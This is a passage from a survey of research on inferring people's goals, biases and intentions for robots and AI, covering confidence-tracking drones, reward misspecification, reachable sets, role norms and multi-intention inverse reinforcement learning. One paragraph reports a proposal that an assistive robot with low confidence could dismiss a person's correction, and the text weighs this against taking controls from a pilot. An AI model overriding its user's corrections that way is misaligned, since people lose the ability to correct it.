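All of this concerns simulated people with one bias each. The researchers had good reason to simulate them, because a real person's true reward function is unknown and an inference can't be checked against it. They suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when teaching robots, but they did not test this.

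### Limited attention and unfinished learning

Recent work has extended the approach to what people notice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who keeps only some of the surrounding objects in mind. Each possible selection C gets a score, made up of the value in the real world of the plan it leads to, minus the number of objects in it, plus the driver's habitual biases, such as a tendency to disregard ice. Higher-scoring selections are more likely. The driver then plans as if nothing else were on the road. To infer the biases, the observer adds up the possibilities:

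P(actions | biases) = Σ P(actions | C) · P(C | biases)

The difference matters most when somebody makes a dangerous mistake. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car they haven't seen. Under the noisily rational model, the step is evidence that they care little about being hit. A model of attention can explain the step by their not having seen the car, which would justify braking or shouting.

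Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a strange enough reward function could also explain the behaviour of a simulated driver who tended to disregard ice. They gave inverse reinforcement learning the driver's true rewards for reaching the goal and hitting obstacles, then let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the discount factor, the rate of random actions and β. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A richer reward function might have fitted better, but it would have described a driver who likes particular patches of ice, and that description would fail on another road.

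The researchers also simulated 215 drivers in ten scenes from a dataset of real traffic, and reliably recovered their attentional biases from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving each. No human drivers took part. The method assumed that the observer knew the driver's reward and that the driver chose what to attend to only once, at the start, so it would not account for a driver whose attention shifts partway through, such as by glancing at a phone.

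People who don't yet know what they like pose a different difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The paper proves what an observer can learn from such a person under two assumptions about how the person learns.

Under the weaker assumption, known as no regret, the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best option by predicting that the person will repeat their last choice. But the observer can't learn how the other options rank. A viewer who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. A helper needs to know which is true once there are no thrillers left to watch.

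Under the stronger assumption, the person's choices approach the noisily rational formula, so they still choose worse options occasionally. How often they do so reveals the strength of their preferences. If a viewer ends up choosing thrillers four times as often as comedies, thrillers are worth more to them by ln(4)/β, or 1.39 at β = 1. The observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough and the observer knows β, although the guarantee is weak for options the person rarely picks. As with the far-sighted walker, an observer can't tell how much people care if their choices are flawless. The theorem also assumes that the person's own estimates eventually become exact, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that this doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

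### A list of biases without an end

One objection is that nobody can list every bias. Chan and colleagues accept that people have a mix of biases, some of which psychologists have yet to discover, and Freedman and colleagues expect that models of people will always be somewhat wrong. The same behaviour can also have several explanations, each implying a different reward. Someone who walks to the near café may like it better, may be short-sighted, may not have noticed the far one, may believe it is closed or may dislike the risk of finding it full. With enough biases to choose from, a machine could reconcile almost any behaviour with almost any reward, and the model would no longer be compact. Some researchers have tried to learn the biases from data instead of listing them, and others have worked out how much an error in the planner can affect the inferred reward.

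Defenders can reply that an incomplete correction can still be worth making. When Chan and colleagues gave the observer a model of the person with the right type of bias but the wrong severity, it still did much better in many cases than an observer who assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when the simulated person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps and the observer assumed that they discounted the future steeply. A rough idea that someone is short-sighted was enough to improve the inference, but inferring that person's reward more accurately than a rational person's takes a precise model of the bias.

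This reply works only if the designer assumes roughly the right bias, and the behaviour being explained may not reveal which bias that is. Reddy and colleagues addressed this by giving people known goals and observing their mistakes, and the researchers who fitted β did much the same. An engineer could do this with anyone who will use a machine regularly, such as a patient learning to steer a robot arm or a pilot in a simulator, as long as their habits in the test carry over to the real task. The designer of a self-driving car can't test a stranger waiting at a kerb this way and has to choose a bias in advance. A bad choice can make the car's inferences about the person's intent less accurate than if it had ignored their behaviour.

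## The case for trusting a reward model only while it explains the person

A designer who can't study a stranger's biases in advance can instead accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and have the machine check it against each new step the person takes. Fisac and colleagues built this check into their drone, which shares a room with a walking person. The person may head for a spot the software doesn't include, or walk round a spill that isn't on its map. The drone can respond without knowing the reason, as long as it detects that its forecasts have stopped working and allows for more possibilities until they work again.

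### β as the machine's confidence

Fisac and colleagues keep the noisily rational formula but treat β as a measure of how well the model currently describes the person, so it can change from one second to the next. Someone who walks round spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but a model that predicts a straight path describes them badly, so the software should lower β.

The software holds a probability for each of about ten values of β. After every step the person takes, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

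P(β | step) ∝ P(step | β) × P(β)

Suppose the person's goal is 10 metres ahead and they can step one metre forward, left, right or back. As before, the Q of a step is minus the sum of its length and the straight-line distance then left to the goal. A sideways step leaves √101 metres, or about 10.05, so its Q is about −11.05. To keep the example small, the software considers only two values of β, 10 and 0.05, and starts with even odds.

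| Step | Q | Probability at β = 10 | Probability at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −10 | 0.9999 | 0.263 |
| Left | −11.05 | 0.00003 | 0.250 |
| Right | −11.05 | 0.00003 | 0.250 |
| Back | −12 | 0.000000002 | 0.238 |

A sideways step is about 9,000 times as likely at β = 0.05 as at β = 10, so seeing one reduces the probability of β = 10 from 0.5 to about 0.0001. A forward step is only 3.8 times as likely at β = 10 as at β = 0.05, so seeing one raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.79. The probability of β = 10 therefore falls much faster than it rises. After one sideways step, it would take seven forward steps to make β = 10 the more likely value again. Fisac and colleagues reduce this effect by moving the probabilities slightly back towards equality after each observation, so that older steps count for less.

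The software forecasts the next step by averaging the predictions from each value of β, weighted by that value's probability. Before the person has moved, it gives a forward step a 63 per cent chance. One forward step raises that to 85 per cent, whereas one sideways step lowers it to 26 per cent and makes the other three directions almost as likely as a forward step. To look further ahead, the software repeats the calculation from every position the person might have reached. The predicted positions form a narrow band towards the goal when confidence is high and spread out in all directions when it is low.

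### From the forecast to a flight path

The drone's planner builds a path point by point and checks each point against the forecast of the person's position at that moment. Because the drone can drift from its plan, the planner uses a precomputed bound on the drift to work out a rectangle on the floor where a person could collide with the drone. It rejects the point if the forecast probability that the person will be inside the rectangle exceeds 1 per cent.

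In the example above, consider a spot one metre to the person's left, one step from now. A drone with β fixed at 10 would fly there straight away, and one with β fixed at 0.05 never would, because it always gives the person about a 25 per cent chance of stepping left. A drone that starts with even odds and tracks its confidence would stay away until the person had taken three forward steps, when it would put that chance at about 0.4 per cent.

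The 1 per cent limit applies to each moment separately. Fisac and colleagues estimate the risk along a whole path as the risk at its most dangerous moment, and they acknowledge that this is optimistic. If a path carries a 0.9 per cent risk at each of five moments, the planner accepts it, although the overall risk could be from 0.9 to 4.5 per cent. They argue that the drone compensates by replanning continually, so it can abandon a path as the risk rises. Replanning only helps if the drone can get out of the way in time, and theirs flew at up to 0.25 metres per second around people who walked at about 1 metre per second.

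### Forty-eight recorded walks

To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups. They replayed the recordings while a simulated drone flew to a target through the same space. One version of the drone tracked its confidence, and the other two fixed β at 0.05 and 10, respectively.

| Set-up | Closest approach to the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a goal the drone knows | Similar for all three drones | Similar for all three |
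| Known goal, with a coffee spill the drone doesn't know about | Confidence tracking kept the drone further away | Shorter with confidence tracking |
| Two known goals, then one the drone doesn't know | Similar for all three drones | Several seconds shorter with confidence tracking |

Confidence tracking made no difference when the model was right, as its designers intended. When people turned towards the unknown goal, it did not increase the closest distance, and its only benefit was a faster flight. The evidence that it makes the drone safer therefore comes from the spill scenario. Even there, the researchers compared it with two extreme fixed values of β, chosen to illustrate typical failures, and a moderate fixed value might have done better than either extreme.

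The method also assumes that the person doesn't react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues argue that this assumption is cautious, since someone who steps aside makes a collision less likely. But a person who swerves to avoid the drone is no longer taking the straight-line route, so the drone would lose confidence in its model of the person and might swerve too. The simulations could not test this, because the people in them were recorded without a drone present. The researchers also flew a real drone around a walking person as a demonstration, but left models of two-way interaction to future work.

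### Corrections that fit no reward the robot can represent

The same kind of error can do lasting damage when a robot learns from people. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee, and its reward function has only three features: smooth motion, the cup's height above the table and its distance from a laptop. The user pushes the arm because the cup is tilting. An ordinary learning algorithm has to attribute the push to one of these features, so it may conclude that the user wants the cup at a different height.

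*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimates β together with the reward. If some reward on the list explains what the user did, that reward gets a high β. If every reward on the list needs a low β to explain the behaviour, the user probably cares about something that isn't on the list. Doubling a reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so the paper fixes the overall size of the reward weights to make β comparable across rewards.

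A robot that reacts to a push while moving has no time for the full calculation, so the researchers use a shortcut. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual one:

β ≈ k / (2λ · (|push|² − |gentlest push|²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Suppose the only known feature is height. A push of 2 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 5. A push of 2 straight down would have changed the height just as much and has a squared size of 4, so the difference is 1. For a push of 2 down and 10 sideways, the difference is 100, so the estimated β is a hundred times lower. Someone who only wanted to lower the cup probably wouldn't have pushed that way. The robot then changes its reward in proportion to the probability that a known feature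 explains the push, and leaves it unchanged if none does.

Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm, correcting either the cup's height or its tilt. The robot's reward included the feature they were asked to correct in only half the tasks. When the feature was missing, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a method with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When it was included, the two methods performed about equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants rated the methods significantly differently on how much the robot learned by mistake, but not on how well it did the task or understood them. This is unsurprising, since ignoring a push it can't explain doesn't teach the robot to keep the cup upright.

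The researchers suggest that when its confidence is low, a robot in a joint task could stop and ask, and an assistive robot could dismiss the person's correction and carry on. Dismissing the correction is risky when the person has a good reason that the designer forgot. Low confidence shows only that the model and the person disagree, so it would not be enough to justify taking the controls from a pilot, who might be incapacitated or might have seen something the machine hasn't.

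A reason on the robot's list can also explain behaviour well when the person acted for a reason that isn't on it. In another experiment, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's list. From one starting position, the robot correctly reported low confidence in every reward. From another, some people's paths also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced its confidence, because other people's paths had not avoided the laptop.

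A pedestrian who stands at the kerb waiting for a gap in traffic presents the same difficulty, because the model predicts that someone waiting for a bus will also stand. Suppose the car's software starts with even odds on β = 3 and β = 0, and even odds on the two intents, crossing and waiting for a bus. After two moments of standing, the probability it assigns to β = 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although the pedestrian still intends to cross. Confidence tracking would help the car only after the pedestrian did something that neither intent explained.

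Adding more rewards to the list makes such mistakes more common, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, because one of them is then more likely to fit by accident. The robot needs more varied input to detect that no single reward explains all of it. False alarms also occur, as when people were asked to keep the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, but the robot's reward was higher for lowering it all the way at once and sliding it along the table, so a single natural demonstration looked like a poor attempt even though the reward included the right feature.

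### How long it takes to notice an error

In the worked example, a single sideways step was enough to make the probability of the higher β collapse, partly because the two candidate values were so far apart. With candidates of β = 1 and β = 0, the same step would lower that probability only from 0.5 to 0.43. A designer can speed up detection by choosing a high top value, but then a harmless sidestep also causes an alarm.

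In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated the shortest time in which such a predictor could detect that its model of the person was wrong. They treated the probability it assigned to each value of β as a system controlled by the person's movements. They then used control theory to find the movements that would most quickly raise the probability that β was 0 rather than 1 from 50 to 90 per cent. In their simulated bookshop, the software expected a person to walk to the door and observed them about twice a second.

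The shortest possible time for the software to detect that its model didn't explain the person was between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. At the assumed walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person could cover between half a metre and 1.6 metres in that time. Detection was quickest in the open space near the door, where walking directly away from the door shows that the person isn't leaving. In a cramped corner, every step that avoids the shelves could be part of a route to the door, so the evidence builds up slowly. Detection also took longer when the software started out more confident in its model.

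These times are a best case because they assume the person moves in the way that reveals the error soonest. An ordinary customer browsing the shelves could take much longer to expose it. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that robots keep more distance from people in confined parts of a building, where the predictor is slowest to detect a mistake, but those places also have the least room to do so.

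The same mathematics can give the longest time a machine might need to recognise someone's intent. The researchers used this for a simulated car turning left across the path of an oncoming car, which might go straight on or turn. The first car prepares for both possibilities up to a chosen moment, then commits to one. When the researchers set that moment at a third of a second by rule of thumb, and the car initially treated both possibilities as equally likely, the two cars collided in many trials. Waiting for the calculated worst-case time left an average gap of 0.55 metres at the closest point. It also left the car an average of 3.42 metres from its destination, compared with 6.88 metres when it prepared for both possibilities throughout. But the worst case covered only drivers who kept fairly close to the model of one of the two manoeuvres, so the car would have had no such protection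 from a driver who did something else.

### Planning for everything a person could do

A low β widens the forecast, but it does not make the machine plan for the worst case. At β = 0.05, the model assumes the person chooses a new direction almost at random at every step, whereas real people with an unknown goal usually keep going in the same direction. In the worked example, the low-confidence model puts the probability of four steps to the left in a row at about 0.4 per cent. That is below the drone's limit, so the planner would accept a point four metres to the left of someone walking steadily towards it. It would correct the plan as the person approached, if it had time.

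A reachable set avoids this problem by dropping the probabilities. It contains every position the person could physically get to within a given time, whatever their reasons. For someone who can walk at 1 metre per second in any direction, the set is a circle whose radius grows by 1 metre every second. The person can't hit a robot that stays outside the circle, as long as the assumed top speed is right.

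The drawback is that the circle soon covers all the available space. Fisac and colleagues confined their drone to an area 3.66 metres square, and from its centre a person can reach any corner in 2.6 seconds. A drone that planned three seconds ahead on this basis would have nowhere to go. In one comparison in Bajcsy's *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot using the worst-case forecast had to leave the room. In another, a simulated car had to merge in front of a human driver. Because it guarded against everything the driver could do, the car made an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre and then abandoned the merge, although the driver was willing to cooperate.

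Bajcsy uses the worst case only as a fallback. The car infers how the other driver responds to it and avoids a smaller set of situations while the driver keeps behaving that way. If the driver stops fitting the model, the car goes back to guarding against the worst case. A version that could not detect the mismatch ended in a collision. She also describes a compromise for robots near pedestrians, in which the robot uses the model only to exclude very unlikely actions and prepares for any combination of the rest. In the worked example, a threshold of 1 per cent would exclude everything but the forward step at β = 10 and nothing at β = 0.05, so four steps to the left would count as possible at low confidence.

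Neural networks trained on recorded traffic often have no explicit reward function, but a machine can track its confidence in them too. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) does this for Trajectron++, a network that predicts a range of steering and acceleration for each nearby car. The method keeps the centre of the predicted range and divides its variance by the confidence β, which could fall from 1 to 0.03 if the other driver did something the network had considered unlikely. At the lowest confidence, the predicted spread became nearly six times as wide. A second network, which had learned reachable sets in advance, then found the set for the widened range in about 4 milliseconds.

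They tested the method on two scenes from a collection of 1,000. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the right-hand lane in front of a simulated car travelling at 21 metres per second. With confidence tracking, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked gently to a halt. Without it, the car detected the danger 10 metres before the line, braked as hard as it could and crashed. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign, and again the simulated car avoided a crash only with confidence tracking.

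These two scenes show that the method can work, but not how often it would help. Nakamura and Bansal picked rare manoeuvres that the network was likely to get wrong, and tuned the lowest value of β by hand until the car was safe in both scenes without being too cautious. They didn't report how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The reachable sets also fell well short of the physical worst case, because they covered only the middle 7.5 per cent of the adjusted prediction for each control. At the lowest confidence, that corresponds to about 41 per cent of the network's original prediction. A driver who stays at the edge of that range for three seconds can still end up far from the expected path, so the sets cover more ground than the percentages suggest. But a driver who steers harder than the range allows could end up outside the sets.

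### Asking for the missing reason

A drone that has lost confidence in its model can reasonably keep its distance, but a robot that is supposed to help someone has to find out what it got wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method in which a robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks the person to demonstrate the task again with that feature in mind.

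They give each feature its own β, so the probability of a demonstrated path becomes

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · fᵢ(path))

Here fᵢ is a feature, such as distance from a laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it during the demonstration. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the prediction. If the distance from the laptop varies widely across demonstrations, the person may not care about it (θᵢ near 0) or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright (βᵢ near 0). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

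The robot compares how much each feature varied in the person's demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the person is paying attention to that feature and in simulations where they are not. A language model first removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance from a fork. The robot then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to the feature it mentioned and less to the others.

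Twelve people tested the questions on a real robot arm. They gave three extra demonstrations in each of three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after being told which feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers scored the learned reward by the quality of the paths it selected, on a scale from the worst available path to the best. Naming the feature raised the score slightly, by 0.021, whereas the other two conditions lowered it slightly, by 0.018 and 0.016 (p < 0.001 for both differences).

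Most of the benefit came from the robot knowing how to interpret the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues weighted all the features equally, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the score too, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. In practice, though, the robot can justify that weighting only if it has asked about the feature, because otherwise it doesn't know what the person was attending to. The questions didn't reduce the effort people reported. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt and two preferred no guidance.

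The explanation always named the correct feature, so the study tested people's answers but not the robot's ability to find the right question. Merker and colleagues tested that step only in simulation. The robot can ask only about features already on its list. If a user pushes the arm for an unlisted reason, the method of Bobu and colleagues can reveal that something is missing, but the robot cannot name it. Merker and colleagues point out that language models can now suggest features from a task description, which could make the list longer. In their own experiments, however, they wrote the list themselves and the language model only chose from it.

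## The case for changing goals, plans and norms in place of a fixed reward

A robot carrying a cup might ask someone how much they care about its distance from a laptop. The question assumes that they already have an answer, but they might have to work one out on the spot, and might give a different one if the cup were empty or the laptop were old. Some researchers conclude that people have no fixed reward function, so a machine that looks for one will treat a temporary judgement as a lasting preference.

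*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the philosophical argument for this view. It draws on economics, philosophy and computer science, reports no new experiments, and offers a research agenda rather than a decisive proof.

### Values, preferences and roles

The argument starts from the fact that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason. Suppose someone tells a robot to carry a bowl of soup slowly. They may be worried about the soup spilling, or about the robot waking a baby. When the bowl is empty, the robot can speed up in the first case but not in the second, so a robot that has learned only the preference can't tell how fast to move.

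A defender of reward functions would add spills and noise as features, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many of the values people act on can't be reduced to features a robot could observe. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it.

One proposal models a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as the situation allows, and finally acts on the result. Someone choosing between the stairs and a lift might evaluate both for exercise and for speed. The weights on exercise and speed are constant in an ordinary reward function, but in this model the person sets them when making the decision, and being late for an appointment can change them.

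People can't always weigh one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, which is known as a preferential gap. A reward function can't represent this gap because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

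An invented example shows how a gap would appear in behaviour. A patient uses a robotic walking frame with two settings, one safer and the other allowing more independence, and picks each half the time. Under the noisily rational formula, the two settings must be worth the same to the patient. The manufacturer then makes the safer setting quieter, and the patient picks the quiet version over the noisy one 95 per cent of the time. The formula now predicts that the patient will also pick the quiet version over the independent setting 95 per cent of the time, whatever the value of β. But a patient who can't rank safety against independence may still pick each about half the time, because a little less noise doesn't help them rank the two.

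Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people. They also accept that a single reward works well enough in narrow situations where people readily trade one value for another, such as buying groceries or planning a journey. Walking across a room and reaching for a cup probably belong here too. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to a machine that helps someone over months, across many parts of their life, than to one that predicts their next few steps.

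If a person has no settled reward function, a helpful machine needs a different aim, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it follow the norms of its role. A machine with a narrow job should meet the standards for that job, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant admits it is unsure what the person wants and doesn't assume that a preference from one situation holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and leaves the decision to them. It lets their values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it can refuse to harm others on their behalf.

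A norm that the user chooses the food would have addressed the complaint about Javdani and colleagues' fully automatic robot arm, without any estimate of how much each user values control. But the norms would also have to specify how much help is appropriate for tasks of different difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide what the norms should be.

According to the paper, chatbot developers already do something similar. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether each one is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. This is some evidence that a machine can learn role norms from human judgements, but it comes from text, and the paper does not test the idea on a robot.

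### What a plan adds to a want

A reward function also has no obvious place for a decision already made. Bratman (1987) treats an intention as an element of a partial plan. Someone who intends to catch the 8.15 train has settled where they are going but perhaps not how they will get to the station. *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman, 2017) explains that such a plan poses problems about how to carry it out, rules out some solutions and guides action. *The Stability of Intentions* calls the role of ruling out solutions a "filter of admissibility". For example, the traveller no longer considers a breakfast that would make them miss the train, however good it would be.

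Plans also have to meet standards that wants do not. A person can want to spend the evening both at home and at the cinema, but can't sensibly plan to do both. People are expected to stick to a plan, too, unless they have a reason to reconsider it. Bratman (2016) finds the source of these standards puzzling, since it sometimes seems better to pursue a goal through inconsistent intentions.

The pedestrian waiting at the kerb is easy to describe in these terms. They have already decided to cross, and standing still is part of their plan for getting through the traffic. The noisily rational model instead treated each moment of standing still as a new choice.

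Commitment can also change which way a person goes. Suppose someone in a station hall can leave by either of two equally good exits and sets off for the northern one. A barrier then forces them back until the southern exit is one metre nearer. If the reward is minus the distance walked, the noisily rational formula gives the southern exit a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. Someone who has decided on the northern exit may instead walk round the barrier.

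People do behave like this in experiments. *Intention beyond Desire* (journal version by Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports four signs of commitment that only humans showed. They stuck with a plan after setbacks, avoided paths that might tempt them to change it, settled on it gradually, and formed the next plan before finishing the current one. Avoiding temptation is especially hard to explain with an ordinary reward function, because the usual calculation of Q assumes the person will act as well as possible later, so an extra option can never make a position worse.

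A fixed reward could include a penalty for changing one's mind, but the reward would then depend on the person's current plan. The machine can't see that plan, so it would have to infer the plan as well as the reward.

### Several rewards with switching between them

In a hidden-state model, a person has several reward functions, each representing an intention, and only one is active at any moment. The machine observes where the person is and what they do, and has to infer which intention is behind each step.

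Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, set this up with two assumptions. Each action follows the noisily rational formula for the active reward, and the next intention depends only on the current one. A table Λ gives the switching probabilities, with Λⱼₖ the probability of moving from intention j to intention k. If zₜ is the intention at step t, the machine can update its belief after each action:

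P(zₜ = k | actions up to t) ∝ P(aₜ | sₜ, Rₖ) × Σⱼ Λⱼₖ · P(zₜ₋₁ = j | actions up to t−1)

The sum is the probability that intention k is active, before accounting for the new action. The factor in front of the sum measures how well that intention explains the action.

In the kerb example, suppose the pedestrian has a 10 per cent chance of switching between "cross" and "wait for a bus" at each moment. At β = 3, the forecast chance of a step into the road after two moments of standing is about 10 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, and it stays near that level however long they stand. The car is right to be more careful, but the model is still wrong about the pedestrian, who has wanted to cross all along. The car would be just as careful around someone who really was waiting for a bus.

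Zhu and colleagues' algorithm estimates both the rewards and the switching table from a complete recording of behaviour. It starts with a guess at both and calculates how probable each intention was at each step, using later actions as well as earlier ones. It then re-estimates each reward from the steps that probably belong to it, updates the switching table from how often one intention probably followed another, and repeats the process. The researcher chooses the number of intentions.

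Zhu and colleagues' method predicted behaviour better than an earlier one in which the reward drifts smoothly over time, both in a simulated grid and in recordings of mice in a maze. They take this as evidence that intentions change in steps. But on the simulated grid, their method did better even when both were limited to one intention, so part of its advantage came from a better way of estimating rewards. Allowing a second intention improved both methods.

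Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) applied this method to people in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in public goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a pot that benefits the whole group but costs the contributor. A model with two intentions, roughly to cooperate and to keep the money, predicted decisions in 10-round games better than a model with one. Some players kept to one intention, but 21.4 per cent of all participants were "Switchers", who alternated between the two.

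It is doubtful that the Switchers had intentions in Bratman's sense. Their estimated chance of switching was 39 to 48 per cent per round. At 50 per cent, a player's current intention would be no help in predicting the next one, so the model would be hard to distinguish from one in which the player chooses almost at random. Hausladen and colleagues reject that reading and suggest that the players were trying out strategies. They point out that Switchers made up 41 per cent of players in 7-round games, 34 per cent in 10-round games, 10 per cent in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. But different people played each length, and nobody asked them what they intended.

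### Switching that depends on the past

A switching table predicts the next intention from the current one alone. A person who gives up on a locked door after the fifth attempt is responding to all five, but the table assigns the same chance of giving up after each attempt.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the table with a small recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary of the recording at every step. From that summary it assigns a weight fₖ to each intention, and the method combines the weights with the noisily rational formula:

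P(zₜ = k) ∝ fₖ(history) × P(aₜ | sₜ, Rₖ)

Suppose the network gives "carry" a weight of 0.8 and "grasp" 0.2, and the next action has a probability of 0.1 under "carry" and 0.6 under "grasp". Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.08 for "carry" and 0.12 for "grasp", so "grasp" becomes more likely, at 60 per cent. The rest of the procedure resembles that of Zhu and colleagues, alternating between updating the network and updating the rewards.

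To check that the memory mattered, Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a small grid with barriers. Each collision raised its frustration by one point, and its chance of giving up and turning back was 15 per cent per point, up to 90 per cent. Their method, PRISM, explained held-out journeys best, slightly ahead of the switching-table method. It also estimated the value of each position more accurately than that method, with average errors of 2.40 against 2.51 for the agent's original goal and 5.60 against 6.12 for turning back. Sheng and colleagues claim the lowest error for both intentions, but in their own results a method with a single reward had a lower error for the original goal, at 2.06.

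In recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze, PRISM found three intentions, which the researchers interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for a rival that also used history. If these are averages per move, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 0.52, and the rival gave it 0.48. The comparison may overstate how well PRISM predicts moves, because in the grid and the maze the network's input at each step includes the action as well as the position. If the test scores used weights computed from that input, they measure how well PRISM can explain a move it has already seen.

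The third dataset came from people steering robot arms by remote control. PRISM divided the recordings into four phases, which Sheng and colleagues named approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. The fit kept improving as they allowed more intentions, up to the maximum of six, but they showed four because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. The analysis therefore did not establish how many intentions the operators had. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does infer the number, but it assumes that each recording has only one mode of behaviour, which rules out switching between intentions within a recording.

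PRISM works on complete recordings and can't yet follow a person's intention in real time. One variant could be adapted to do so. In preliminary tests it fitted the data about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret. PRISM's network also learns a separate representation of each position in the maze, so what it learns about switching would not carry over to another maze. PRISM therefore loses some of the generalisation that made reward models attractive.

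### Intent written as a program

Switching models can represent that grasping usually comes before carrying, but they cannot directly express that it must. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents a person's intent as a short program that takes a description of a scene and produces instructions for a planner. The instructions can require a result, put several results in order, or impose a constraint along the way. "Put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" needs all three. In a kitchen with different utensils, the same program finds and sorts those utensils, and the planner works out new movements.

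The robot has to infer the program from one to three demonstrations, without receiving the instruction in words. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, proposes a set of candidate programs. A planner then scores each one by how reasonable the demonstration would have been if that program were the person's intent. The model receives the scores and the reasons for any failures, revises the candidates, and the cycle repeats.

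Scoring begins by rejecting any program that the demonstration doesn't satisfy. To score the remaining programs, the planner compares the person's strategy with others that would have achieved the same result. If someone carries a mug to a shelf by way of the sink, the route suggests that the sink was part of the plan, but only if a more direct route was available.

The planner also takes into account how easily each strategy can go wrong. It simulates many ways of carrying it out and calculates a robust cost, F:

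F = −(1/β) · log(average of exp(−β · cost), with failed attempts counted as 0)

Suppose one strategy for moving a mug has a cost of 1 but works only once in ten attempts, and another has a cost of 2 and always works. At β = 1, F is 3.3 for the first and 2 for the second. The program then applies the noisily rational formula to these values of F, with a separate β for the choice of strategy. If this second β is also 1, the reliable strategy has a probability of 0.79, even though the other has a lower cost when it succeeds.

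The score also rewards programs for being specific, which stops the robot from choosing a vague goal that fits every demonstration. Any demonstration of placing a mug upright on a coaster also satisfies the simpler goal of placing it on the coaster. If only one in 50 of the equally efficient ways to place the mug there would keep it upright throughout, a demonstration that keeps it upright is about 50 times as likely under the program that requires this.

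Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method on 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world. Some depended only on which objects went where, and others added counting or conditions, such as moving the circles if there was a triangle and the boxes if there wasn't. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the inferred program produced the right result in a new scene.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scoring | Language model without planner scoring |
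|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30 | 19 |
| Spatial | 3 | 59 | 22 |
| Spatial with conditions or counting | 3 | 24 | 14 |

People also found these tasks difficult when they watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote down what they thought the task was. With three demonstrations, the program method identified the intent more often than people who had seen only one. When it could offer five candidates, it did as well as people giving a single answer.

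Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm with four long sorting and tidying tasks, which a person demonstrated through a virtual-reality headset. The method found the right program for three of the four tasks, with either one demonstration or three. Its plans met the person's goal in 42 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. The three-demonstration figure fell to 10 per cent when the researchers removed the planner's scores and left the language model to reason alone. These percentages describe plans in reconstructed scenes, and the arm often missed or dropped objects when it carried the plans out.

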